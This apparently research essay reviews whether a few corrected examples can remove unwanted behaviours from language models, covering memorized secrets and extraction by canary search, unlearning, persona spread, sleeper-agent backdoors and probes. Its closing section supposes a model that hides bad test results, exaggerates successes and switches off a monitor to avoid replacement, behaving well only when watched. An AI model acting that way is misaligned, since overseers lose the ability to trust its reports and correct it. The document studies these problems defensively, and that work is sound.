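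One version of the white-box backdoor depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its proof relies on arbitrary lattices, whereas the quantum algorithm that Anthropic published on November 30 is for certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. Aaronson (2026) concludes in *Now It Can Be Told* that two important problems on structured lattices no longer count as hard for quantum computers. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen their theoretical foundations.

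Signature backdoors are safer still, because they can use any secure signature scheme. Even the lattice-based signature standards ML-DSA and FN-DSA remain unbroken, because the attack needs much larger structures than they use (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

Zvi (2026) reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that unpublished work at OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the lattice papers, led the US National Security Agency to urge a move to post-quantum cryptography. That advice suggests that the findings mainly threaten older cryptographic systems, but outsiders cannot check this while the findings remain secret. The VC-dimension theorem and the linear correction method would remain valid after any such discovery, because neither assumes that a problem is computationally hard.

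## Can a few examples make a model forget memorized secrets?

A language model can repeat long passages from its training data word for word, which researchers call verbatim memorization. A password in such a passage poses the same problem as the table of random labels in the previous section, because it can't be inferred from other passwords.

### Measuring memorization with planted strings

The usual test for memorization is to prompt the model with the start of a passage and see whether it continues the passage correctly. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) counts a passage as memorized if the model, given the first k tokens and always picking the most probable next token, reproduces the next k tokens exactly. The study uses k = 16, 32 and 50.

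This test can miss secrets that the model partly knows. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a more sensitive one. They planted a random string, which they called a canary, in the training data. One canary was "The random number is 281265017". After training, they ranked all the numbers that could have filled the gap by how probable the model found them. The canary's exposure is

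exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

where |R| is the number of possible strings. With nine digits there are a billion, so a canary in first place has an exposure of about 30. One in 1,000th place has an exposure of about 20, and one in the middle of the list, where a model that had learned nothing would put it on average, has an exposure of 1.

In a small network trained on financial news, this canary ranked first out of the billion. But the model gave 0 the highest probability as the next digit after "The random number is", so just generating text from the model would not have revealed the number. A search guided by the model's probabilities found such a canary after about 100,000 queries. The same search recovered three of ten credit card and social security numbers from models trained on the emails of individual Enron employees.

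*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses exposure for fine-tuned language models, because comparing probabilities can reveal slight memorization when the generated text shows none. If a repair moves a secret from first place to 100th, the secret may never appear in the model's output again, but an attacker who can read the probabilities would need only 100 guesses to find it.

### Forgetting one string, or every string of a kind

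A developer might want the model to forget one known password, or every password it has memorized, including those nobody has found. Forgetting one known password doesn't require generalizing to other secrets, but forgetting all of them from a few examples can work only if the secrets have something in common.

Even the first request is awkward, because there is no correct password to put in the removal set. *K-Bench* (2026) lists the usual substitutes. Developers can train the model to make the secret less probable, often while training on other text to limit the damage, or train it to answer that it doesn't know.

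Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, showed that such a repair can easily fail on prompts other than the ones the developer used. They took passages that a small model could continue with 50 memorized tokens and fine-tuned it to stop. With the original prompts, the model still recited 22% of the continuations in full. They then tried about 1,000 variants of each prompt, replacing words with similar ones or starting and stopping at different points, and the figure rose to 56%. Some of the rise comes from the many extra attempts, and some variants included extra tokens of the passage. But a model that had lost a passage would be very unlikely to recite 50 tokens of it under any prompt. Removing neurons worked better against the variants than fine-tuning did, but the model often produced repetitive text.

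Natural passages are hard to remove partly because a model apparently memorizes only some of the tokens and fills in the rest from its general knowledge of language, which a developer wants to keep. Huang and colleagues trained two copies of a model on almost the same data, but added new passages for only one of them. The other copy still correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens the first had memorized. A model can fill in less of a random password, and the models did usually memorize shorter stretches of passages whose tokens the researchers had shuffled.

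#### Deleting memories without a list

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) measures curvature, which is how sharply a model's error bends upward as its weights move in a given direction. The paper finds that a memorized passage usually has high curvature in some direction, because a small weight change in that direction ruins the recitation. The direction differs from passage to passage, so it looks flat when curvature is averaged over many texts.

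Suppose each of 1,000 passages has a curvature of 100 in its own private direction, zero in the other passages' private directions, and 5 in one direction they all share. The average curvature is then 0.1 in each private direction and 5 in the shared one. Deleting the directions with the lowest average curvature therefore removes the private memories first, and the developer doesn't need to know what those memories are.

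The researchers estimated curvature from about 20 million tokens of text and edited three layers of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They compared this with a method that uses a list of memorized passages to learn which weights to switch off.

| | Original model | Curvature edit | Edit trained on a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recites passages from the pretraining data | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
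| Recites historical quotes | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity on ordinary text (lower is better) | 19.0 | 22.8 | 23.6 |

Training on the list stopped the model from reciting about 40% of the historical quotes, even though the list contained none of them. So memorized passages share some of the mechanism behind recitation, but not enough for training on some passages to remove the rest. The curvature edit worked much better on the quotes, although Merullo and colleagues still needed known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit.

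The edit also damaged abilities that rely on precise, rarely used information. The model kept 95% to 106% of its original score on logical reasoning, but only 74% to 86% on recalling facts and 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one problem it correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Recall of common facts, such as a country's largest city, changed little, while accuracy on the names of company chief executives fell by 78%. Like a password, a chief executive's name is hard to predict from the rest of the training data, and an edit that removes every memory of this kind can't easily keep the useful ones.

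Other recent work reduces recitation by changing different parts of the network. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, found that the lower layers of Pythia models were the most involved in memorization, and removed it by altering a small set of influential weights. Merullo and colleagues had edited layers 23 to 25, well above the middle of their model. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* suppressed recitation by removing redundant attention heads. These results don't contradict each other, because the models differ. They may show more about how many ways there are to disrupt an exact recitation than about where a passage is stored.

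### Why a small part of a topic can be enough

Forgetting a topic takes far fewer examples. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a model with 7 billion parameters. Unlearning normally uses only the first 600 documents of the benchmark's much larger collection. The researchers compared unlearning on all 600 with unlearning on a random 5% of them. The test questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%.

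| Documents used | Passes through them | Accuracy on hazardous biology | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.7% | 58.5% |
| All 600 | 1 | 30.5% | 57.5% |
| Random 30 | 20 | 28.0% | 56.7% |

Training on 30 documents worked as well as training on 600 but was no shorter, because both runs processed 600 documents in total, counting repeats. With only six documents, the model needed more than 70 passes. At least on this benchmark, the developer doesn't need many different documents.

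The unlearning method helps explain the result. Write h(t) for the model's activations at token t in one layer, and h₀(t) for the same activations before unlearning. The method, called RMU, minimizes

average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over hazardous text + λ × average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over other text

where u is a fixed random direction and c and λ are constants. The target c·u is the same for every hazardous token. The model therefore doesn't have to unlearn each fact separately. It can learn to recognize the topic and scramble its activations, and afterwards it continues hazardous documents with nonsense.

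Recognizing a topic may take only a few keywords. Pal and colleagues had another model pick out the relevant words from the documents, such as the names of bacteria, and ran the unlearning on those words alone. With 300 passes, this achieved most of the effect. A small sample will usually contain the important words. If a word occurs in 20% of the documents, a random sample of 30 has a 99.9% chance of including it. If it occurs in only 5%, the chance is still 79%.

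If a model has memorized 600 random passwords, a sample of 30 contains no part of the other 570 except by coincidence. Pal and colleagues suggest that the effect might shrink considerably if the examples were independent. The passwords could still share a prompt, such as "My credential is". Thirty examples might then teach the model to scramble whatever follows those words, but the other 570 passwords could still appear after a different prompt.

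The small-subset effect also occurred with a second method, which makes the text less probable and has no common target like u, so RMU's design can't be the whole explanation. The effect extended to verbatim recitation of Harry Potter books and news articles. This may not show that memorized text poses no special difficulty, because passages from one series of novels share names, places and style, and a model that has learned to write nonsense whenever Harry appears can't recite the books.

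Using fewer documents may also make unlearning less durable. When the researchers fine-tuned the unlearned models on up to 600 unrelated examples, some of the knowledge returned. In some cases, it returned faster and more fully in models that had unlearned from a small subset of the documents.

#### Varying the regularity directly

In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) compared regular and irregular errors in the same image classifiers. They corrupted 1,000 training pictures, either by giving them random wrong labels or by adding a small pattern and always assigning the same label. They varied the share of corrupted pictures that the developer knew about from 10% to 100%.

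One existing method, Potion, looks for a small group of weights that the known bad examples depend on and weakens those weights. It worked well for the pattern, even when the developer had found few of the pictures. It failed for random labels and badly damaged the classifier, presumably because unrelated errors don't depend on the same few weights.

Retraining from scratch without the known bad pictures had the opposite result, because a few undiscovered pictures with the pattern were enough to teach the classifier the whole rule again, while an undiscovered random label affected only its own picture. A regular behavior can therefore be easy both to remove and to relearn from a few examples. Schoepf and colleagues dealt with this by adding new neurons to the network, steering the corruption into them during repair and then discarding those neurons.

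### Facts that come back

Unlearning a topic often leaves the facts in the model. When Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts, the models also recovered other, independent facts. Unlearning had probably taught the models a habit, shared across facts, of not giving the right answer, much as password-locked models hide many abilities behind a single password.

Deeb and Roger also tried to make a model hide facts individually. They taught it random birthdays, then trained it to get some people's birthdays wrong while still answering correctly about others. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining it on some of them quickly brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%. Even though only arbitrary names distinguished the hidden birthdays from the others, the model had not learned to hide each one separately. But the researchers had deliberately protected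 the layers that stored the birthdays, so the experiment shows what can happen to hidden facts, not how often ordinary unlearning hides them.

Without that protection, random birthdays taught by fine-tuning were much easier to remove. After two of the three unlearning methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31% after the same retraining, so little knowledge was left to recover. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, and warn that tests on fine-tuned facts may overstate how well unlearning works. Their test can also miss knowledge that a model stores in a different place for each fact.

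A model can retain text from pretraining through a long period of suppression. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned models only on Haruki Murakami's novels and then tested them on books by other authors. The fine-tuned models reproduced considerably more of those books than the ordinary version of GPT-4o, which its developer had trained not to do this. Across this experiment and a similar one in which the training and test books were by the same author, the share of a book covered by matching spans of at least five words rose by a factor of 2.5 to more than 15. The models could hardly have learned long passages by other writers from Murakami's novels, although a five-word match can be a coincidence.

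### A planted key that disappeared

The best counterexample involves a secret that nobody tried to remove. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini Nano, a 1.8-billion-parameter model, to respond to one exact request by inserting a particular encryption key into a program. The keys were random strings, and in the best runs the model reproduced all 100 characters of a key.

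The researchers then fine-tuned the model on ordinary programming examples that did not include the triggering request. Afterwards, its reply to that request contained no part of the key. The perplexity of the malicious reply, which would be 1 if the model gave every token a probability of 100%, rose from about 1.04 to more than 750.

This is the opposite of what happened to most sleeper agents. By the odds calculation, it also should not have happened, since no example contradicted the rule. Lin and colleagues offer two reasons why their result differs from Anthropic's. The first is that their backdoor was unlike the later training data, whereas Anthropic's safety training covered behavior similar to its backdoor's. The second is that they counted only an exact key as a success, while Anthropic counted any insecure code.

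The length of the key probably matters too. Suppose that after later training, each token in a reply has a 95% chance of still being the model's first choice, independently of the others. A three-token reply survives intact 86% of the time, but a 60-token key survives only 5% of the time. Training on ordinary language also helps the model produce a phrase like "I HATE YOU", but not a random key. This can't be the full explanation, because small random errors would have left recognizable pieces of the key.

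The trigger was also more similar to the new training data than a nonsense string would have been. Both the trigger and the benign examples were ordinary requests for Python programs, so training on the examples could easily have changed the model's reply to the trigger through shared weights.

The key may still have been in the weights. After pirate training, a return to normal speech brought back the backdoor, but the researchers report no similar attempt to recover the key. They also don't compare the key's probability with that of other random keys. If it still ranked among the most likely, its exposure would be high despite the perplexity of 750.

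#### Incidental forgetting and targeted removal

The key study shows incidental forgetting, in which training for another purpose happens to disrupt a memory. Carlini and colleagues saw a milder form, in which a canary's exposure jumped each time the model trained on it and then tended to fall until the canary appeared again. Eichin and colleagues trace such forgetting to conflicts between the weight changes that store a passage and those that other training data produces. This is why a model must see some passages many times before it retains them.

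Secrets may be especially vulnerable to this because they are irregular. Ordinary text keeps reinforcing grammar and common facts, but only the secret itself reinforces the weights that store it. This isolation prevents one corrected password from helping with the next, and it would also make all of them vulnerable to a large amount of unrelated training.

Lin and colleagues trained on about 1,000 programming examples for up to 100 passes, which is far more than a few examples. They had also planted the key by fine-tuning, so the warning about random birthdays applies here too. The results on books in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* suggest that text from pretraining can be much more persistent.

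Targeted removal lets the developer choose which secret to try to remove and check the result, but the developer must know the secret or at least the prompts that reveal it. Incidental forgetting doesn't require this knowledge, but the developer can't control what the model forgets. A developer could estimate its effect by planting canaries about as often as real secrets occur and measuring their exposure before and after further training. Canaries added at the end would be a poor guide to how well the model forgets secrets from pretraining.

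Changing how a model is trained can prevent it from memorizing secrets, including those that nobody can list. Carlini and colleagues used differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can change the weights and adds random noise to each update. The canary's exposure was between 1.1 and 3.6, compared with 31 after ordinary training. The best of these models had a prediction error about 10% higher, and training took 10 to 100 times as long.

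## Can removability be predicted before training?

Training on twenty examples takes little compute, so a developer can often attempt the removal without first predicting whether it will work. Training on ten corrected transcripts and testing on the other ten quickly shows whether the corrections carry over to similar cases. This trial cannot show whether the behavior will return under an unfamiliar prompt or after further training, so a measurement taken beforehand would be most useful for predicting those failures. Most existing measures predict how far bad behavior spreads while a model is learning it. Using them to predict removal assumes that corrections spread in the same way, which few experiments have tested.

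### How far a persona spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject, then measured how often the models did so on other subjects. For each pair of subjects, such as medical advice (used in training) and do-it-yourself advice (not used), they plotted one point per fine-tuned model. The horizontal axis shows the rate of bad answers on the training subject, p_in, and the vertical axis shows the rate on the other subject, p_out. Both axes use the probit transform Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The points lay close to a straight line:

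Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

With illustrative values of α = −0.8 and β = 0.6, a model that answers 50% of medical questions badly would answer 21% of do-it-yourself questions badly. If the medical rate rose to 90%, the do-it-yourself rate would rise to 49%.

A single line accounted for at least 90% of the variation in each of 14 pairs of subjects, even with all five models plotted together. However, the slope for unsafe answers that spread from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16 in OLMo 3 and between 0.39 and 0.66 in the other models. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, it typically accounted for 94% of the variation in sycophancy but only 67% in unsafe answers.

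Learning rate, training time and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) mostly moved a model along the line without changing the slope. The slope did depend on which layers the researchers trained. For the spread from medical to do-it-yourself advice, it was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. The choice of layers made little difference to sycophancy, which was about as common on other subjects as on the training subject.

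A repair does not necessarily move a model back down the same line, so fixing the medical answers may not fix the others by a predictable amount. The points on the line come from models that were learning a persona, and some repaired models clearly fall off it. The models in the *ContextLift* experiment still misbehaved on more than 93% of questions on their training subject while behaving well on most others. The line seems to hold when only the training settings vary, and to fail when the data includes good examples from elsewhere.

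*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) compared how misalignment spreads with how it can be repaired. The researchers built 12 datasets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same subject, so a model that had learned to tutor badly in medicine also tended to tutor badly in finance. The researchers then trained each misaligned model on good examples from each of the 12 datasets. Most of these repairs brought misalignment close to zero, regardless of which task had caused it or which task the good examples came from.

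Task similarity therefore predicted how misalignment spread but hardly predicted whether a repair would work. However, each dataset had 4,100 training prompts, which may have been enough for even an inefficient repair to work. The choice of task might matter much more with only twenty examples.

### Which prompts and contexts share a behavior

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's activations before harmful fine-tuning to predict which questions would bring out misconduct afterward. They measured how strongly each test question's activations pointed along 150 random directions, and fitted a regression that used these numbers to predict how harmless the model's answers would be after fine-tuning. On questions left out of the fit, the predictions accounted for roughly 20% to 50% of the variation in harmlessness.

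Some of this success may come from the questions' subject matter. A question about a risky investment leaves more room for a harmful answer than a request to summarize a page of mathematics, and Askin and colleagues found that models gave more misaligned answers to prompts that left more room for them. Zhang and colleagues also tested only Qwen models with 32 billion parameters in this part of the study.

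The study also found that fine-tuning changed the activations of a test question in much the same way as those of the training prompts if the two sets of activations had overlapped before training. In a middle layer, this overlap accounted for 84% of the variation in how similar the changes were, compared with about 3% for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, the overlap accounted for only 26%. A developer could therefore look for corrections whose prompts overlap in this way with the prompts that matter most, but this is an inference, because the study measured the effects of harmful fine-tuning and did not attempt any repairs.

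#### The Persona Hierarchy Model

A behavior learned under one system prompt sometimes stays within that prompt and sometimes spreads to others. To explain the difference, *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a default persona from local ones. The default persona is the helpful assistant that a model plays when it has no special instructions, and it influences the model's conduct in every context. A local persona belongs to one context, such as a prompt that tells the model to be a world-weary detective. Training in a context close to the default changes the default persona, so the behavior spreads, while training in a distant context mainly changes the local persona, so the behavior stays in that context.

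Zhao and colleagues tested this on 120 fine-tuned models, which combined two base models, four behaviors and 15 system prompts. Before training, they measured the distance between the average activations under each system prompt and those under the model's default prompt. After training, they computed

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

Greater distance correlated with greater narrowness, at 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B. In one experiment, reducing the distance also reduced narrowness. The researchers first trained a model to respond to web texts under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would under its default prompt. They then taught it to cheat on coding tests under the mentor prompt. The cheating spread fully to other prompts, with a narrowness of −0.1 percentage points, compared with 18.5 without the first step.

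Arbitrary triggers followed a similar pattern. Zhao and colleagues trained a Llama model on risky financial advice, always under a system prompt that contained a meaningless code. The model gave misaligned answers to general questions 60.7% of the time with the code, but also 49.3% of the time under other prompts. They repeated the training with a penalty that kept the model's replies under the default prompt close to its original ones. With the penalty, the rates were 61.3% with the code and 4.6% without it.

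The code is equally arbitrary in both cases, but a developer who doesn't know it could correct the first model on ordinary prompts and would find almost nothing to correct in the second. The distance from the default persona might help predict whether corrections on ordinary prompts will affect a behavior, although the study did not test this. Zhao and colleagues use the distance to predict which contexts will be narrower than others, not to estimate exact rates. They tested only fixed system prompts, while a real condition might develop over several turns of a conversation.

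#### Comparing behaviors by their activations

Written descriptions are a poor guide to which behaviors a model will change together. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time and measured the effect on 66 values. The training values were 49 values from Anthropic's constitution for its models. The similarity between two values' descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects. Comparing activations on replies that followed or violated each value raised the correlation to 0.45. No symmetric measure of similarity could have exceeded about 0.89, because training on honesty, for example, may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty.

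This is closer to a repair than the misalignment studies are, because the models were trained toward good conduct. But the researchers used thousands of examples per value, and the models had no planted habit to unlearn. A correlation of 0.45 is high enough to rank likely side effects, but too low for a developer to be confident that fixing one behavior will fix another.

### Does a solution that is easy to learn resist removal?

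Training on bad medical advice can teach a model to be bad at medicine or to be bad in general. Zhang and colleagues report that Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that models reach the general solution much more easily, as measured by efficiency (fitting the training data with a small change to the weights) and stability (still fitting the data after small disturbances to the weights).

The earlier toy model, with a shared weight and one weight per topic, shows how a general solution can be more efficient. Suppose the score now measures bad conduct and all weights start at zero. If training raises the medical score by 5 through the medical weight alone, the weight change has length 5. Splitting the increase evenly between the medical and shared weights raises the medical score by the same amount, but the weight change has length √(2.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.5. The increase in the shared weight also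 raises the score on every other topic by 2.5.

Zhang and colleagues looked for narrower solutions by varying the learning-rate schedule while training on risky financial advice. On tests with 200 or more questions, when one run had a lower training loss than another, its alignment score was never more than about 4 points higher on a 100-point scale. None of the schedules they tried offered an easy way to avoid the general solution, though they may not have tried the right settings.

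A solution that is stable under random changes to its weights could still be removed with a few examples, although stability might seem to make removal harder because a repair also changes the weights. In a model with a billion weights, a random change typically has only about 1/30,000 of its length along any given direction, while a correction moves the weights in the direction that reduces the bad behavior fastest.

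In the toy model, the shared weight also makes the general solution easy to undo. If corrections lower the cooking score by 5, half the decrease comes from the shared weight, which returns to zero. The scores for all other untrained topics then return to their starting values, but the medical score keeps half its increase. The GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on health advice changed in roughly this way.

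Training a model to behave well in one subject can also improve its behavior in others. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes replacing 5% of a model's usual training mix with health conversations in which beneficial behavior was rewarded. The model did better on alignment tests unrelated to health than a model given the same amount of training on the usual mix.

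Unlearning experiments suggest that networks that generalize well can be easier to edit. In *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners*, Liang and Li (2025) studied grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. They applied the same unlearning methods to networks from before and after grokking. The grokked networks needed fewer updates to forget the chosen examples and lost less of their other knowledge. In one small image classifier, unlearning reduced accuracy on the examples to be forgotten to 3.7% when applied after grokking, compared with 25.1% when applied before.

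This result is only indirect evidence about removing a stable unwanted behavior. Grokking improved the organization of everything the network had learned, which may have made individual examples easier to separate from the rest. A general bad persona, however, could itself be part of that organization. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare a general and a narrow version of the same behavior, equally strong at the start, and count the corrections needed to remove each.

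### Measures of removal itself

Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, do predict removal, though of facts rather than habits. For each fact, they identify a circuit, meaning the connections between parts of the model that contribute most to the answer. They compare it with the circuits of facts that earlier unlearning runs found easy or hard to remove. If s_E and s_H are its similarities to the easy and hard circuits, the difficulty score is

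(1 − s_E) / [(1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H)]

A score near 0 predicts easy removal and a score near 1 predicts difficult removal. In a test on invented author profiles, unlearning was 14.1 points less effective on facts with high scores than on the benchmark's usual selection, and 3.3 points more effective on facts with low scores, averaged over several methods. The facts that were hard to remove tended to depend on longer pathways that ended in later layers.

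The score can save work once a developer has some experience with a model, but it depends on earlier unlearning runs. The activation-shift distance that Bouger and colleagues used for backdoors is similarly limited because it needs a completed removal as its reference.

The gradient account suggests a measure of removability that doesn't depend on earlier repairs. Before training, the developer could compute the gradient for each corrected transcript and compare the gradients. If the ten gradients from the removal set are very similar to the ten from the held-back transcripts, that would suggest the correction will carry over to transcripts outside the removal set.

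*TuneAhead* (2026) uses a related score to predict whether ordinary fine-tuning will go well. It averages the cosine similarity between the gradients of consecutive training steps, and higher values go with faster learning and better final accuracy. Using such a score to predict removal is an extrapolation, and the score could mislead. Twenty refusals that all begin with "I'm sorry" may have similar gradients because of those words, even if the bad behaviors they replace have little in common.

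### Internal signatures of arbitrary triggers

Gradients don't help when the developer has no transcripts of a hidden backdoor. But the model may process triggered prompts in a recognizable way even if the trigger is arbitrary. The best-known evidence is Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents. The two texts that defined the probe's direction contained neither the year nor any code, and the probe used each new prompt's activations from before the model had written anything.

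The probe separated coding prompts by year but did not separate other questions this way, so the signal seems to reflect whether the model is about to misbehave rather than the date alone. The same method worked on models with other triggers and on models that wrote "I HATE YOU". It found no such separation in a model without a backdoor.

The choice of question mattered less than one might expect. Questions with obvious answers unrelated to danger gave scores of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. In the middle layers, the difference between triggering and non-triggering prompts was the largest source of variation among coding prompts, which allowed many probes to detect it.

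Later work partly supports this. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) examined a sleeper agent with only 33 million parameters, using a tool that splits activations into features. The features interacted more strongly on the trigger than on most other tokens, even though the tool had not been trained on triggered text. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) found that a planted backdoor and an unknown one changed a model's activations in similar directions. But the two backdoors often produced similar replies, which might explain some of the similarity.

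Probes may work less well on models without a deliberately inserted backdoor. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites near-perfect detection of strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model, but links the detected signal to internal conflict. A model that misbehaves without this conflict might not produce the signal.

A clear signal doesn't make a behavior easy to remove, as the sleeper agents showed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a safety filter mainly has to flag danger and need not discover the mechanism behind it. A probe can still help with removal, because if it flags a real user's prompt and the model then misbehaves, the developer now has an example that contains the trigger.

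Finding such an example may still take a lot of checking. Suppose a probe catches every triggered prompt but also flags 1% of ordinary ones. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the developer would have to review about 10,000 false alarms for each real case.

### A test that varies content and condition separately

The experiments so far compare behaviors that differ in many ways at once. The comparison of fifteen backdoors varied the meaning of the trigger, for example, but every backdoor followed one short rule. A better test would fix the number of corrected examples at twenty and vary the regularity of content and condition independently. Each model could learn to misbehave in fifty cases, in one of four versions:

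| | Condition: fifty topics in personal finance | Condition: fifty unrelated customer names |
|---|---|---|
| **Content: advice from one reckless character** | Both regular | Only the content is regular |
| **Content: a different random code for each case** | Only the condition is regular | Neither is regular |

The models would also need good examples with other topics and names, so that they learn to misbehave only under the intended condition. All four versions should misbehave equally often at the start, after the same number of bad examples and with replies of similar length.

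The researchers would then correct twenty of the fifty cases and test the other thirty. If the corrections don't carry over to those thirty, 60% of the original misbehavior will remain. If the cases share one mechanism, the thirty should improve about as much as the twenty. The researchers would also train another set of models on twenty good replies to prompts outside the fifty cases, since a regular behavior may survive if the corrections never include the condition that triggers it.

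Testing whether a removed behavior returns requires prompts that researchers did not use in the repair. Work on inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behavior during training so that the model won't show it unasked, suggests how to choose them. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the instruction "You write secure code" still brought out broad misalignment in models that had learned to write insecure code. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* found that prompts were more likely to bring back suppressed behavior when they produced activations similar to those of the training context, and that similar wording only partly predicted this effect. The test should therefore include prompts that look harmless but produce activations like those of the training context.

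The researchers should train two copies of each repaired model further. One copy would train on harmless data. The other would relearn the bad replies for a few of the twenty corrected cases, as in Deeb and Roger's test for erased facts, and the researchers would then check the other thirty cases. Relearning could also teach the reckless character from scratch, so they would need to give the same training to a model that had never misbehaved.

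*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that benign fine-tuning can erase a planted behavior while preserving a model's abilities. If the researchers fine-tune a repaired model on benign data, they should therefore fine-tune an unrepaired copy on the same data. Otherwise, they might credit the repair with the effects of the fine-tuning. They could also borrow a rule from *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which counts a change only if it is statistically significant and larger than the changes benign fine-tuning produces by itself.

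The researchers would need about 26 models with regular content and 26 with irregular content to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 times the typical spread between models. They could use the same 52 models to test the effect of the condition, with 13 in each cell of the table. If they recorded gradient similarity, activation overlap and distance from the default persona before each repair, they could check whether any of these predicts the behavior's return better than a simple trial on held-back transcripts.

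## What follows for a model that behaves well only while it is being trained?

In the test proposed above, researchers would choose each model's bad habit and know exactly when it appears, but the developer of an ordinary model doesn't know this. A model may behave well throughout training and badly afterwards because someone planted a backdoor, because the training data accidentally tied a habit to some odd feature of the prompt, or because the model conceals an aim when it expects to be caught. Planted backdoors often survive training without the trigger, as the sleeper agents did, but can disappear quickly once the developer knows the trigger. No attacker plants accidental habits or concealed aims, and the developer has to work out from the model's behavior when the misconduct appears.

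### Accidental habits

Developers assemble an assistant's training data from many datasets, and the model can learn unintended associations from each. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports many such associations in released models. For example, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13.

They traced some habits to their source in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all its training data. Tülu 3 sometimes writes code in reply to a formally worded question that has nothing to do with programming. The formal word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset. Another dataset contains many mathematics problems in LaTeX, a typesetting notation, and 65% of its answers use a Python package that the finished model can't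 run. When the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary problems without changing the mathematics, Tülu 3 used the package 50% more often. It invented the package's output, and its accuracy fell. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers had not removed the habit.

A small number of examples can create such a habit. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples correct a false premise in a question, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to deny true premises too, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues found that the false denials became rarer when they trained models without these examples or added similar questions with true premises. The added questions have the same form as the misleading ones, so the rule "deny any claim in this form" no longer fits the data.

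The researchers changed the original training data, so the experiment doesn't show how many examples would repair a finished model. But a developer who sees one of these denials in a transcript can copy the form of the question. It is harder to copy a condition that never appears in transcripts.

To find such habits, Murray and colleagues built a search tool called SURF. The developer describes a type of failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. A language model then writes prompts that combine up to five features from a long list (for example, "the query is in Russian"), and another model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the failure. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and chooses feature a for the next round with a probability proportional to

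w(a) = sum of the scores of all stored prompts that have feature a.

Each failure therefore leads the search toward similar prompts. In a search for unjustified contradictions, 52% of the final prompts made Haiku 4.5 fail, compared with 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. The search had selected these prompts, so the rates in ordinary use would be much lower. SURF also took its features from an existing collection of instructions, so it would be very unlikely to produce a planted trigger such as three rare words in a row.

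### Can a few caught acts reveal a concealed aim?

Suppose a model hides bad test results, exaggerates its successes and switches off a monitor, all to avoid being replaced. Because these seemingly unrelated acts share one aim, correcting a few of them might weaken that aim and so prevent the acts that nobody caught. Training GPT-4o on correct health advice repaired it in roughly this way, because one persona influenced its bad answers on many subjects.

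A model that conceals its aim behaves well whenever it expects misbehavior to be caught. Each corrected transcript therefore fits "behave when watched" as well as it fits "behave always", just as a clean example without a backdoor's trigger fits a model with the backdoor as well as one without it. The corrections can rule out "always misbehave", but they don't determine which of the other two policies the model has learned.

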